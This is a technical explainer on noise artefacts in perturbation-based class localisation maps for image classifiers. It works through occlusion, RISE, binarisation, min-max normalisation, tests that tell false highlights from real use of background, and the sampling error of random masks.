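# Noise artefacts in perturbation-based class localisation maps and how binarisation changes what they show

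## What is a perturbation-based class localisation map, and where does binarisation enter?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a number for every class in a fixed list, such as "dog", "goldfish" or "tennis ball". The class with the highest number is the classifier's answer. A class localisation map is a grid of numbers over the image, each showing how much that place supports the classifier's number for one chosen class. It usually appears as a heatmap, which for "dog" might be red over the dog's head and blue elsewhere. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) call it an "attribution map" in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, and list "saliency map" and "interpretation map" among its other names.

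To make a perturbation-based class localisation map, a researcher repeatedly covers, blurs or replaces part of an image, runs the classifier again, and attributes the change in the class score to the altered part. These maps often highlight scattered spots away from the object. Either the classifier used those spots or the procedure created them, and the heatmap looks the same in both cases. Binarisation, which turns graded values into zeros and ones, happens once early in the procedure and again at the end. Both steps affect how many spots appear and how solid they look.

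### The class score

The number for a class comes in two forms. The last layer of a neural network produces a raw score S for each class, which can take any value. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k), with the sum running over all classes k.

"Class score" can mean either the raw score or the probability P(c), depending on which one a method records. The difference matters because P(c) can rise without new evidence for class c if a rival class's raw score falls. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images that maximise a class's score.

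Using probabilities instead of raw scores can change which regions a map highlights. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which makes its masks from the network's own internal activations, mapped the class "tiger cat" in a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map highlighted both animals when it was made with raw scores, but only the cat when it was made with probabilities. This single photograph shows that the effect exists but is little evidence of how common it is. It also suggests that the two measure slightly different things, with raw scores reflecting how much evidence there is for a cat and probabilities reflecting how much there is for a cat compared with the other classes.

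### From a masked image to a map

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, showed that 26 explanation methods differ in only three choices: how to remove part of the input, which output to watch, and how to summarise the effect of each part. For images, the removal usually works through a mask, a grid of values from 0 to 1 that sets how much of each pixel to keep. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the standard formula, here with x for the image, m for the mask and b for the baseline, which is whatever goes in place of the removed pixels:

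perturbed image = m · x + (1 − m) · b

The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200, the baseline is a mid-grey of 128, and the mask value is 0.25. The perturbed pixel then has brightness 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 128 = 146. A mask value of 1 would leave the pixel at 200, and a value of 0 would set it to the baseline grey of 128.

The baseline can be grey, black, random noise, a blurred copy of the image or content from a generative model. Blur fits this list poorly because, as Covert and colleagues point out, a blurred region still depends on its original content, and something as large and smooth as a mountain remains visible.

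The oldest and simplest version is sliding occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position, to find out whether their network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". From three example images, they concluded that the network does locate objects.

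In this invented example, a photograph is split into nine square cells, and a dog fills the centre cell and the one below it. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.80 on the intact photograph. We cover one cell at a time with grey, run the classifier on each of the nine altered images, and subtract each new probability from 0.80. Each entry below gives the new probability and then the drop.

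| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 0.02 | 0.68 / 0.12 |
| Centre | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.01 |
| Bottom | 0.82 / −0.02 | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.02 |

The nine drops make up the map. They add up to 1.04 and are not shares of the 0.80, because each one measures the effect of covering a single cell while the other eight stay visible. The bottom-left value is negative because covering that cell raised the probability. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, read such a value as a sign that the region was distracting the model.

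The square often moves by half its width, so that positions overlap and each pixel is covered several times. The researcher chooses the size of the square and the baseline, and both choices can affect the map. When Schlegel and Hänsch varied both for a model that detects floods in radar images, some of the maps contradicted one another, although the model and the image had not changed.

Sliding a patch is one way to choose masks. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) and LIME instead draw many masks at random and combine the results, which LIME does by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses an optimiser to search for the smallest deletion that makes the class score collapse. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark on vision transformers and convolutional networks,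 still includes occlusion, RISE and LIME.

Gradient-based maps, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2013, measure how fast the class score would change under a tiny change to each pixel. Computing one requires access to the network's internals but only one backward pass. Perturbation-based maps measure the effect of a large change, and most require only the classifier's outputs, but the classifier must be run many times.

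### Noise artefacts and off-object highlights

The top-right cell in the invented example has a drop of 0.12 but contains no dog, so it is an off-object highlight, which means any highlight outside the labelled object, whatever its cause. It may also be a noise artefact, which is a highlight that the explanation procedure produced and that does not reflect evidence the model used on the original image.

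Both readings of the 0.12 are plausible. The cell may hold a lead or a patch of lawn, which the classifier has learned to associate with dogs, or the grey square itself may have disrupted the prediction. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) warns that a baseline of one constant value can produce out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those the classifier was trained on, and that predictions on such images are unreliable.

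Classifiers use the background often enough that nobody should assume by default that a highlight off the object is an error. In the best-known case, which Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues retell, researchers deliberately trained a classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow. It then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and the explanation correctly highlighted the snow, which the classifier had relied on, rather than the animal.

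Classifiers can show this effect even when nobody has rigged the training set. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on backgrounds with no object in them, and for the best of these models the correct class was among the top five answers up to about 40% of the time. Placing the objects on plain black, white or noise backgrounds instead of their natural ones lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. In farming images, *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) found that networks could classify patches consisting mostly of background at better than chance on six of eight datasets. These results show that background carries usable information, but they can't show whether the classifier used the top-right cell of one particular photograph.

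An artefact can also fall on the object, where it is very hard to notice because the map looks exactly as a reader expects. This is a weakness of the popular practice of judging maps by how well they match a hand-drawn box around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road helped the classifier to recognise the car, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower. By the same reasoning, a spurious highlight on the car's door would raise the score.

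### Two places where values become zeros and ones

Mask binarisation changes m before the perturbed image reaches the classifier. The pixel with mask value 0.25 had brightness 146. Binarising the mask at a threshold of 0.5 changes the 0.25 to 0, so the pixel takes the baseline's brightness of 128. The classifier then receives a different image and may return a different score, which would change the finished map.

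A sliding grey square has a binary mask from the start, but in other methods a mask that starts out binary may not stay binary. RISE draws random masks of zeros and ones on a coarse grid, then enlarges them smoothly, which introduces intermediate values. The same happens in SIDU, described by Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues (2021) in *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, which thresholds the network's feature maps at 0.5 before enlarging them.

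Map binarisation acts on the finished grid, after the last run of the classifier. It highlights every cell at or above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.10 on the raw drops, the invented map shows three highlighted cells: the two with the dog and the one at top right. The top-right cell, with its drop of 0.12, now looks as important as the centre cell, with its drop of 0.50. The class scores have not changed, and anyone who kept the original grid can choose another threshold without running the classifier again. With mask binarisation, changing the mask requires a new set of runs.

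This division is less clear for optimised masks, because the mask found by the search is also the map. Forcing the mask's values to 0 or 1 during the search is mask binarisation, because it affects the classifier's scores, while thresholding the finished mask for display is map binarisation.

### Min-max normalisation

Thresholds on raw values do not travel well from one image to the next. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) notes that the highest and lowest values differ vastly between images, so researchers usually rescale each map before they threshold it. Min-max normalisation is the usual way to do so. It sends the lowest value in the map to 0 and the highest to 1:

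rescaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In the invented map the minimum is −0.02 and the maximum is 0.50, so the top-right cell becomes 0.14 / 0.52, or about 0.27. If the bottom-left cell contained a ball, and covering it raised the probability of "dog" from 0.80 to 0.98, the drop there would be −0.18 instead of −0.02, and the other eight drops would stay the same. Each entry below gives the rescaled value without the ball and then with it.

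| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.04 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.44 |
| Centre | 0.12 / 0.32 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.28 |
| Bottom | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.08 / 0.29 |

At a threshold of 0.2, three cells light up in the first case and eight of the nine in the second. None of those eight cells showed any change beyond what had already happened without the ball. They were all raised above the threshold by one very low value in the ninth cell.

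*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in real maps. These were class activation maps, which come from a network's internal features rather than from perturbation, but the arithmetic is the same. An exceptionally low minimum raised the whole map, and the highlighted area spread over almost the entire image. The paper's simplest remedy was max normalisation, which divides by the maximum without subtracting the minimum. On a dataset of bird photographs, this raised the average localisation score of one method, Hide-and-Seek, from 60.58 to 65.37, but barely changed that of another, ACoL (59.99 before, 59.68 after).

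Max normalisation would also fix the invented map, since three cells would light up with or without the ball, but it does not work for every kind of map. RISE gives each pixel an average of class scores. When those scores are probabilities, the pixel values cannot be negative and may all fall within a narrow range. If they range from 0.30 to 0.40, dividing by the maximum leaves every pixel at 0.75 or above, so a threshold of 0.2 lights up the whole image.

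The rescaling a paper describes is not always the one its code applies. According to *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, the paper on the CutMix method describes max normalisation with a threshold of 0.15, but its code applies min-max normalisation with the same threshold. A threshold on ranks avoids this problem, because min-max normalisation never changes the order of the values. Simonyan and colleagues used one in 2013, taking the top 5% of pixels in each map as the starting point for outlining the object. However, this selects 5% of the pixels no matter how weak the map is.

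Min-max normalisation similarly hides how small the drops are. If the largest drop in an image is 0.005, its cell still becomes 1.00 and gets the deepest red. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) criticises normalising maps one at a time because their peaks then share a colour even though the underlying magnitudes may differ drastically. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method for mapping where a network responds to a named concept, found that rescaling each image by its own minimum and maximum substantially increased the highlighting on images that did not contain the concept.

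The 2024 study of biological data divides every map in a set by the same value, so a faint map stays faint. Printing the original minimum and maximum beside each map would also work, since readers can use those two numbers to undo the rescaling.

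## How can a false highlight be told from background the model really uses?

A false highlight looks the same on a map as background the model really uses, so telling them apart takes a second experiment. Researchers can experiment on the background itself, or on a classifier built so that they know in advance which pixels can affect the class score. Experiments with such classifiers have shown that several popular methods highlight pixels that could not have affected the score.

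### Why a labelled box does not settle it

The example of the car on a road showed that a map can score badly against a hand-drawn box because it correctly highlights background the model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most of the classifiers in this section. Some bird species may appear there only in front of trees, so a classifier may use the trees as well as the bird. The paper's other example is an X-ray collection in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on it will use the cross, and a user will probably think a map that highlights the cross is bad, although it correctly shows what the model uses.

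A map can also score well against a box while leaving out background the classifier used. *Lost in Context* (2024) shows a map that highlights only the sofa, although the lakeside setting influences the prediction.

### Changing the background and watching the classifier

A more direct approach is to test the background itself, without using the map. When *How Far Is Too Far?* tested six representative models on images with no object in them, their top prediction was still correct 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of the wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, so the background often narrows the options even when it isn't enough to identify the correct class.

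How much the background affects accuracy depends heavily on the class. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) measured how different backgrounds changed accuracy for the same object label. Sky and clouds reliably gave higher accuracy for airplanes than the average background did, while no background made much difference for dogs. Before any further test, a highlight on the sky behind an airplane is therefore more likely to mark background the model really uses than a highlight on the lawn behind a dog.

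How the object is removed also matters. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) deals with models that identify individual jaguars. Blacking out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole, and its outline still gives away the pose and the framing. The study therefore fills the hole with generated background and computes

background ratio = performance on the filled background / performance on the jaguar alone

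A lower ratio means less reliance on the surroundings. In FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic bird images, researchers can instead remove background objects one at a time. *ConEx* (2026) describes background independence as the share of background objects whose removal lowers the raw class score by less than 5%.

In an ordinary photograph, though, removing something means replacing it with something else, which is another perturbation with another baseline. In the invented dog photograph, a grey square over the top-right cell caused a drop of 0.12. If a generated fill causes a similar drop, the cell's original content is the likelier cause. If the drop disappears, the grey square is the likelier cause, unless the fill replaced one patch of lawn with another and so restored the evidence. A single repeat can make one explanation more likely but cannot prove either.

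### Building the answer into the data or the network

Domeniconi and colleagues avoid this problem with artificial images. They place six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and use the same pool of scenes for all six classes. The background therefore carries no information about the class, so they count any highlight on it as an error. Their models reach about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds, which supports the assumption that the models rely on the shapes.

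Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that controlling the data does not control what a network learns from it, since two equally accurate networks can use different information. They trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both indicated the class. It reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a map that ignored the centre would have been correct. This objection weakens claims about which part of a shape a map should highlight more than claims about the background, because a network can easily ignore half of a useful shape but gains little from using background unrelated to the class.

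Zhang and colleagues address this by setting the network's weights by hand. One of their networks, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, only counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour. Every pixel of a counted colour matters equally, and the plain background does not matter. Few real classifiers work like this, so they use the network only to rule out methods that fail on it as unreliable. A method that passes may still fail elsewhere.

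### Grids with disconnected cells

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) cut some of the connections in ordinary trained classifiers. Their extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covers seven convolutional networks.

They started from an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game or GridPG. It joins four photographs into a 2 by 2 grid, each showing a different class and each one that the classifier recognises with a confidence of at least 0.99 when it sees the photograph alone. The researcher then makes a map for one of the four classes and computes a localisation score:

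L = positive attribution in the target cell / positive attribution in all four cells

"Attribution" here means the values in the map. A map confined to the right cell scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. But in GridPG the whole grid can affect every class score. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the score for the other breed, so a highlight on the "wrong" dog may mark features the model really uses.

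DiFull, short for "fully disconnected", removes the ambiguity. It passes each photograph separately through the network's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and gives each cell its own classification head, which turns those features into class scores. Changing the other three cells cannot affect the score for the top-left photograph, so any attribution to them is false. A milder variant, DiPart, sends the whole grid through the convolutional layers and separates only the heads, so pixels near a border can have some influence on the neighbouring cell. Most attribution methods performed similarly on both.

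In DiFull and DiPart, Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to test whether a method highlights anything that looks like the class, even if the network didn't use it. They made a map for each of those two corners in 1,000 grids, giving 2,000 maps per method. For GridPG, they made the same number from 500 grids by using all four cells.

Sliding occlusion, with a 16-pixel-wide square moved 8 pixels at a time, was close to perfect on DiFull because covering part of a disconnected cell does not change the score at all. Errors arise when the square straddles the cell's border, since the method gives equal credit to the pixels on both sides. More attribution leaked across the border in this way when Rao and colleagues applied occlusion to the network's deeper layers, where the grid of features is much coarser.

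This success is only partly reassuring, because DiFull reveals only the false highlights that arise from how a method distributes credit. In the invented dog photograph, the worry was that the grey square itself had disrupted the prediction. DiFull cannot reveal that kind of false highlight, because a square over a disconnected cell cannot disrupt the prediction. It also does not test whether the highlights inside the target cell are right, which is why Rao and colleagues describe a good score as necessary but not sufficient.

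### How much of RISE's poor result is noise?

RISE, which averages class scores over random masks, did poorly in all three settings when Rao and colleagues ran it with 1,000 masks. On DiFull, it concentrated attribution in the right cell for around half the images and produced noisy maps for the rest. Their explanation is that a pixel outside the target cell gets the same credit as the pixels inside it that share its mask.

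That is true of any single mask, but over many random masks, a disconnected pixel is visible as often in masks that reveal the important parts of the target cell as in masks that hide them. The value of every disconnected pixel therefore settles at the average class score over all masks, which puts a flat, positive floor under the whole map. With a limited number of masks, the values also scatter randomly around that floor.

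The localisation score L counts the floor as attribution, which limits how high it can go. If each mask keeps half the image on average, class scores cannot be negative, and the number of masks is unlimited, no pixel's value can exceed twice the floor. A pixel reaches that limit only if the class score is zero whenever the pixel is hidden. If every pixel in the target cell reached the limit, the cells would be in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 : 1, and L would be 0.4. In general, if the masks keep a share p of the image, L cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 3p).

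Real maps will score well below that limit. If the target cell's pixels average 20% above the floor, L is 1.2 / 4.2, or about 0.29, barely better than a uniform map. Yet such a map could rank every pixel in the target cell above every disconnected one, and a reader would see the right photograph highlighted. Masks that straddle the border would usually lower the score a little more, because they give extra credit to disconnected pixels beside the target cell.

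Random scatter probably affects L less, because each cell's total covers about 50,000 pixels and many of the ups and downs cancel, but it affects the map's appearance more. Scatter is the better explanation for the half of the maps that looked noisy, because a flat floor cannot make a map look noisy.

Rao and colleagues also tried 6,000 masks in a subset of their experiments and found similar results. Six times as many masks should cut random scatter to about 40% of its former size, so scatter is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. The floor is a better explanation because extra masks don't remove it. The study did not separate the two effects, but subtracting the average class score from every pixel before computing L could do so.

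Occlusion and RISE maps differ partly because they score irrelevant pixels differently. Occlusion records how much the class score drops when a pixel is covered, so an irrelevant pixel gets zero, while RISE subtracts no baseline, so the same pixel can still get a positive value.

### Highlights where the network has no access

Class activation methods build a map by adding up the network's internal feature maps, each multiplied by a weight. In Rao and colleagues' final-layer tests on DiFull, most of these methods highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one copy could affect the score. These methods give each feature map a single weight for its whole area. If a feature map responds to dog faces and gets a high weight because of the top-left dog, that weight also applies to its response to the bottom-right dog. Layer-CAM, which weights each location separately, did not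 have this problem.

Two of the affected methods, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, find their weights through perturbation. When Score-CAM makes a mask from a feature map that is active on both dogs, the mask reveals both, and the rise in score caused by one dog is credited to both. Rao and colleagues attributed RISE's results to the same effect, but in Score-CAM it does not average out, because the feature map always covers both dogs, while RISE's random masks combine different regions each time.

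Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau found the same fault in a network that sees one image at a time (*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, first published in 2024). They trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet after permanently setting to zero the weights that connect the lower part of the final feature maps to the rest of the network. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still put the correct class among its top five answers for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

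They then made two sets of test images, each image with one object in the visible part and another of the same category in the unseen strip. STACK-MIX joins existing photographs, and STACK-GEN uses a generative model. To measure false highlighting, they squared the map's values in the strip, summed them, took the square root, and divided the result by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives the averages multiplied by 100. The last row, added here for comparison, is calculated from the size of the strip.

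| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| A uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 |

Because of the squaring, a figure of 20 does not mean that 20% of the highlighting lies in the strip. Most methods did much better than a uniform map, but only HiResCAM left the strip blank. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved, for a simpler, untrained network with random weights, that Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image contains activity, including the part the network cannot use. They did not test sliding occlusion or RISE, but occlusion should pass for the same reason as in DiFull, since covering pixels in the strip cannot change the score.

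### Background that helps without identifying the class

A classifier can use background even when it gives no clue to the class. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, discuss suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the class on their own but help a model remove unwanted variation from features that do. Their example is a part of the background that shows how brightly the scene is lit.

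Suppose a classifier has to separate pale fruit, with a brightness of 120, from dark fruit, with a brightness of 80. A lamp adds an unknown amount of brightness to the whole picture, so a reading of 130 could be pale fruit with 10 added or dark fruit with 50 added. The wall behind the fruit always has a brightness of 100 without the lamp, so its brightness becomes 110 in the first case and 150 in the second. Subtracting the wall's brightness from the fruit's gives 20 for pale fruit and −20 for dark fruit, however much the lamp adds.

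Covering this wall with grey would change the classifier's answer, so a perturbation-based map would highlight it. A test on background-only images would not detect this dependence, because the wall alone gives no information about the fruit. Both results would be correct, although they would seem to contradict each other.

Whether such a highlight is an error depends on what the map is for. Clark and colleagues consider it undesirable because they count a feature as important only if it is associated with the class, either statistically or by construction. Someone looking for signs of disease in a scan would want that rule. But the highlight on the wall correctly shows what the classifier computed, so it is not a noise artefact.

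One benchmark tests explanation methods on classifiers trained to recognise block shapes on noisy backgrounds. In one version, neighbouring pixels vary together, so the background next to a shape can act as a suppressor. Across the sixteen methods tested, including LIME and SHAP, popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or simple edge detectors.

### Do maps follow what training made useful?

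Another test of a method is to train the same kind of network twice, once with an informative background and once without, and compare the maps. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, 2025) did this with synthetic images of 82 German traffic signs. Three of their six datasets placed signs in their usual surroundings, so a wildlife warning usually appeared in the countryside, while the other three used random surroundings.

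Kernel SHAP made the maps by hiding blocks of the image in many combinations and estimating each block's contribution. The measure was the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. For the ConvNeXt-Small network and signs seen from the front, this share was 0.659 after training with random surroundings and 0.633 after training with informative ones. The share was higher with random surroundings in eight of nine such comparisons, with differences between about 0.005 and 0.026, so the maps responded to real use of background, but only slightly.

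A much larger amount of attribution fell outside the sign in both cases. Even with random surroundings, about a third of the positive attribution in ConvNeXt-Small's maps was there. Some of this may reflect how a network recognises a sign's outline, since it has to compare the sign with what lies around it to tell a triangle from a circle. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, the share on the sign rose by 0.03 to 0.08. That is more than the effect of informative surroundings, but it leaves most of the off-sign attribution unexplained.

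Smaller blocks lowered the share on the sign further, even though coarse blocks overlapping the sign's edge are an obvious possible cause of a low share. Random scatter might explain the further drop. The main experiment estimated 49 block values from 1,000 samples, while the finest version had 784 blocks. If the number of samples stayed the same, each estimate would have been much noisier.

The choice of method could even reverse the conclusion. For the same pair of ConvNeXt-Small networks, Grad-CAM put more attribution on the sign after training with informative surroundings (0.587) than after training with random ones (0.547). Networks trained with informative surroundings were consistently more accurate on test images of the same kind, but only by a few hundredths of a percentage point on a task where nearly every answer was correct. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to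 the background is not in itself a sign of a bad classifier.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. One training set had the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and a third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image, was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

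The watermark received roughly twice the image's average importance per pixel after all three kinds of training, while the same area without a watermark received about the average. If the maps showed what the networks had learned, the watermark would have stood out mainly for the networks that relied on it. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, depending on the explanation method. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or equally common in both classes explained only 2% to 3%.

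Some of that importance may have been real. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training became less accurate when test images contained one, so the unfamiliar mark affected their output. Networks trained on the balanced set may have learned to subtract this effect, which would make the watermark a suppressor.

A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and accuracy was about the same. But Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did so after two of the three kinds of training. Deconvolution and the other version of relevance propagation still gave the watermarked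 area more importance. For several methods, the highlight depended heavily on whether bright pixels had high or low numbers.

The study tested five methods that all work backwards through the network, but not occlusion or random masks. Its result may not fully carry over to occlusion, which gives a prominent edge no importance if covering it leaves the score unchanged. But the colour effect has a close counterpart in occlusion. Covering a watermark with a black baseline changes its pixels a great deal if it is bright but not at all if it is black, even if the classifier relies on it.

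## How much of the scatter comes from sampling too few random masks?

RISE and LIME draw a few thousand masks at random instead of trying every possible one, so two runs on the same image and classifier give different maps. Using more masks shrinks the difference. Whether the difference matters also depends on how clearly the object stands out from the rest of the map.

### How RISE builds a map

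For an image 224 pixels wide, Petsiuk and colleagues used these steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell independently gets a 1 with probability p and otherwise a 0.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, so that each cell becomes 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut a 224 by 224 window out of the enlarged grid at a random position. This window is the mask.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, run the classifier and record the class score.
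5. Repeat this for N masks, then add the masks together, each multiplied by its class score, and divide by pN.

For a single pixel, this gives

value = (f₁M₁ + f₂M₂ + … + f_N M_N) / (pN)

where fᵢ is the class score under the i-th mask and Mᵢ is that mask's value at the pixel. The divisor pN is the number of times the pixel should be visible on average.

The small grid is meant to avoid the sharp score changes that tiny alterations can cause when every pixel is masked independently. It also reduces the number of possible masks from 2^50,176 to 2^49. The random window prevents the lines of the grid from appearing in the finished map, as they did when Sakowicz (2022) left it out in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*.

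Petsiuk and colleagues set p to 0.5 and, by trial, chose 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. Practice has changed little since. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that thousands are usually required.

### Why an irrelevant pixel does not get zero

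Suppose an image has only two cells, a dog and a patch of lawn. The classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.8 whenever the dog is visible and 0.2 whenever it is not, so the lawn has no influence. With p = 0.5, four masks are equally likely:

| Visible | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Dog and lawn | 0.8 |
| Dog only | 0.8 |
| Lawn only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

With enough masks, each cell's value converges to the average score of the masks that show it, which is why Covert and colleagues classify RISE as a "mean when included" method. The dog gets 0.8. The lawn gets 0.5, which is the average of 0.8 and 0.2 and also the average over all four masks. RISE gives disconnected pixels in DiFull the same kind of positive baseline.

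With only a few masks, the result depends heavily on chance. Suppose four masks show both cells twice, the dog alone once and the lawn alone once. The formula gives the dog (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.2, which is higher than any score the classifier returned. The lawn gets (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.9.

Most of this error comes from dividing by two, the expected number of times each cell would be visible, when each was visible three times. Dividing by three gives the dog its correct 0.8 and the lawn 0.6, which is still 0.1 too high because the dog was also visible in two of the three masks that showed the lawn. Sakowicz calls this "saliency misattribution" and notes that it fades as the number of masks grows.

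### How large is the error?

The same reasoning gives a formula for the error. Let m be the average score when a pixel is visible, and s the standard deviation of those scores. A mask contributes its score to the pixel's sum with probability p, and zero otherwise. The average contribution is therefore pm, the average squared contribution is p(s² + m²), and the variance of one contribution is p(s² + m²) − p²m². Adding up N independent contributions and dividing by pN gives

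variance of the pixel's value = (s² + (1 − p)m²) / (pN)

For the lawn, m is 0.5 and s is 0.3. With p = 0.5 and 4,000 masks, the variance is (0.09 + 0.125) / 2,000, so the standard deviation is about 0.010.

The term (1 − p)m² comes entirely from variation in how often the pixel is visible. The expected count is 2,000, but a typical run misses it by about 32, or 1.6%, which moves a value of 0.5 by 0.008. Dividing by the actual count removes this term and leaves a variance of approximately s² / (pN), or a standard deviation of about 0.007. Getting the same improvement without changing the divisor would take about 2.4 times as many masks, whereas changing it requires no more classifier runs.

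| Masks | Error with expected count | Error with actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| 4,000 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 32,768 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

These figures are for binary masks. RISE enlarges its masks smoothly, which moves many of their values towards the middle of the range between 0 and 1 and lowers the two errors at 4,000 masks to about 0.008 and 0.006.

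An error of 0.010 matters little in the two-cell image, where the dog scores 0.3 above the lawn. In many photographs, though, the classifier can still recognise the object from whatever remains visible, so no single region makes much difference. If the most important region is only 0.03 above the rest, chance can bring irrelevant patches close to it. Among a few dozen such patches, the highest will typically be about two standard deviations, or 0.02, too high, and the lowest about 0.02 too low. Min-max normalisation sets the lowest patch to 0 and the object to 1, so the highest irrelevant patch gets (0.02 + 0.02) / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.8.

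Grid size affects the contrast, even though it does not appear in the formula. Hiding a smaller cell usually changes the score less, so the differences between cells shrink while the error stays about the same. Sakowicz found that 300 masks were usually enough for a coarse grid, but maps from grids finer than 12 by 12 were noisy unless they used more than 10,000 masks.

### Why the noise looks like blobs

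Random error in a RISE map forms smooth patches, which are more misleading than the pixel-by-pixel grain usual in noisy images. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value in every mask, so chance variation in the masks raises them together. With cells 32 pixels wide, errors are almost identical a few pixels apart and become unrelated only at about 64 pixels.

The result is a smooth patch about the size of a dog's head in an ordinary photograph. It has the same soft edges as a correct highlight because the same enlarged masks produced both. Petsiuk and colleagues show failures of this kind, in which the map finds important features but also contains background noise. They attribute the noise partly to using only a subset of the possible masks.

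### Do real maps settle down?

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, used ResNet-50 to make three maps of each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. Each map used an independent set of masks, with a 7 by 7 grid and p = 0.5. They counted a photograph's maps as converged if the distance between them fell below a fixed limit. Even with 32,768 masks, four times the number Petsiuk and colleagues used for this network, the maps converged for only 389 of the 1,000 photographs.

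The exact count depends on the limit, which they set at the peak of the histogram of distances for these same photographs and then checked by eye. More photographs would have passed under a looser limit. The test still shows that some maps remain unstable even at mask counts few users would accept. For one photograph that eventually converged, of a bull mastiff, some pairs of runs had still not converged at 8,000 masks.

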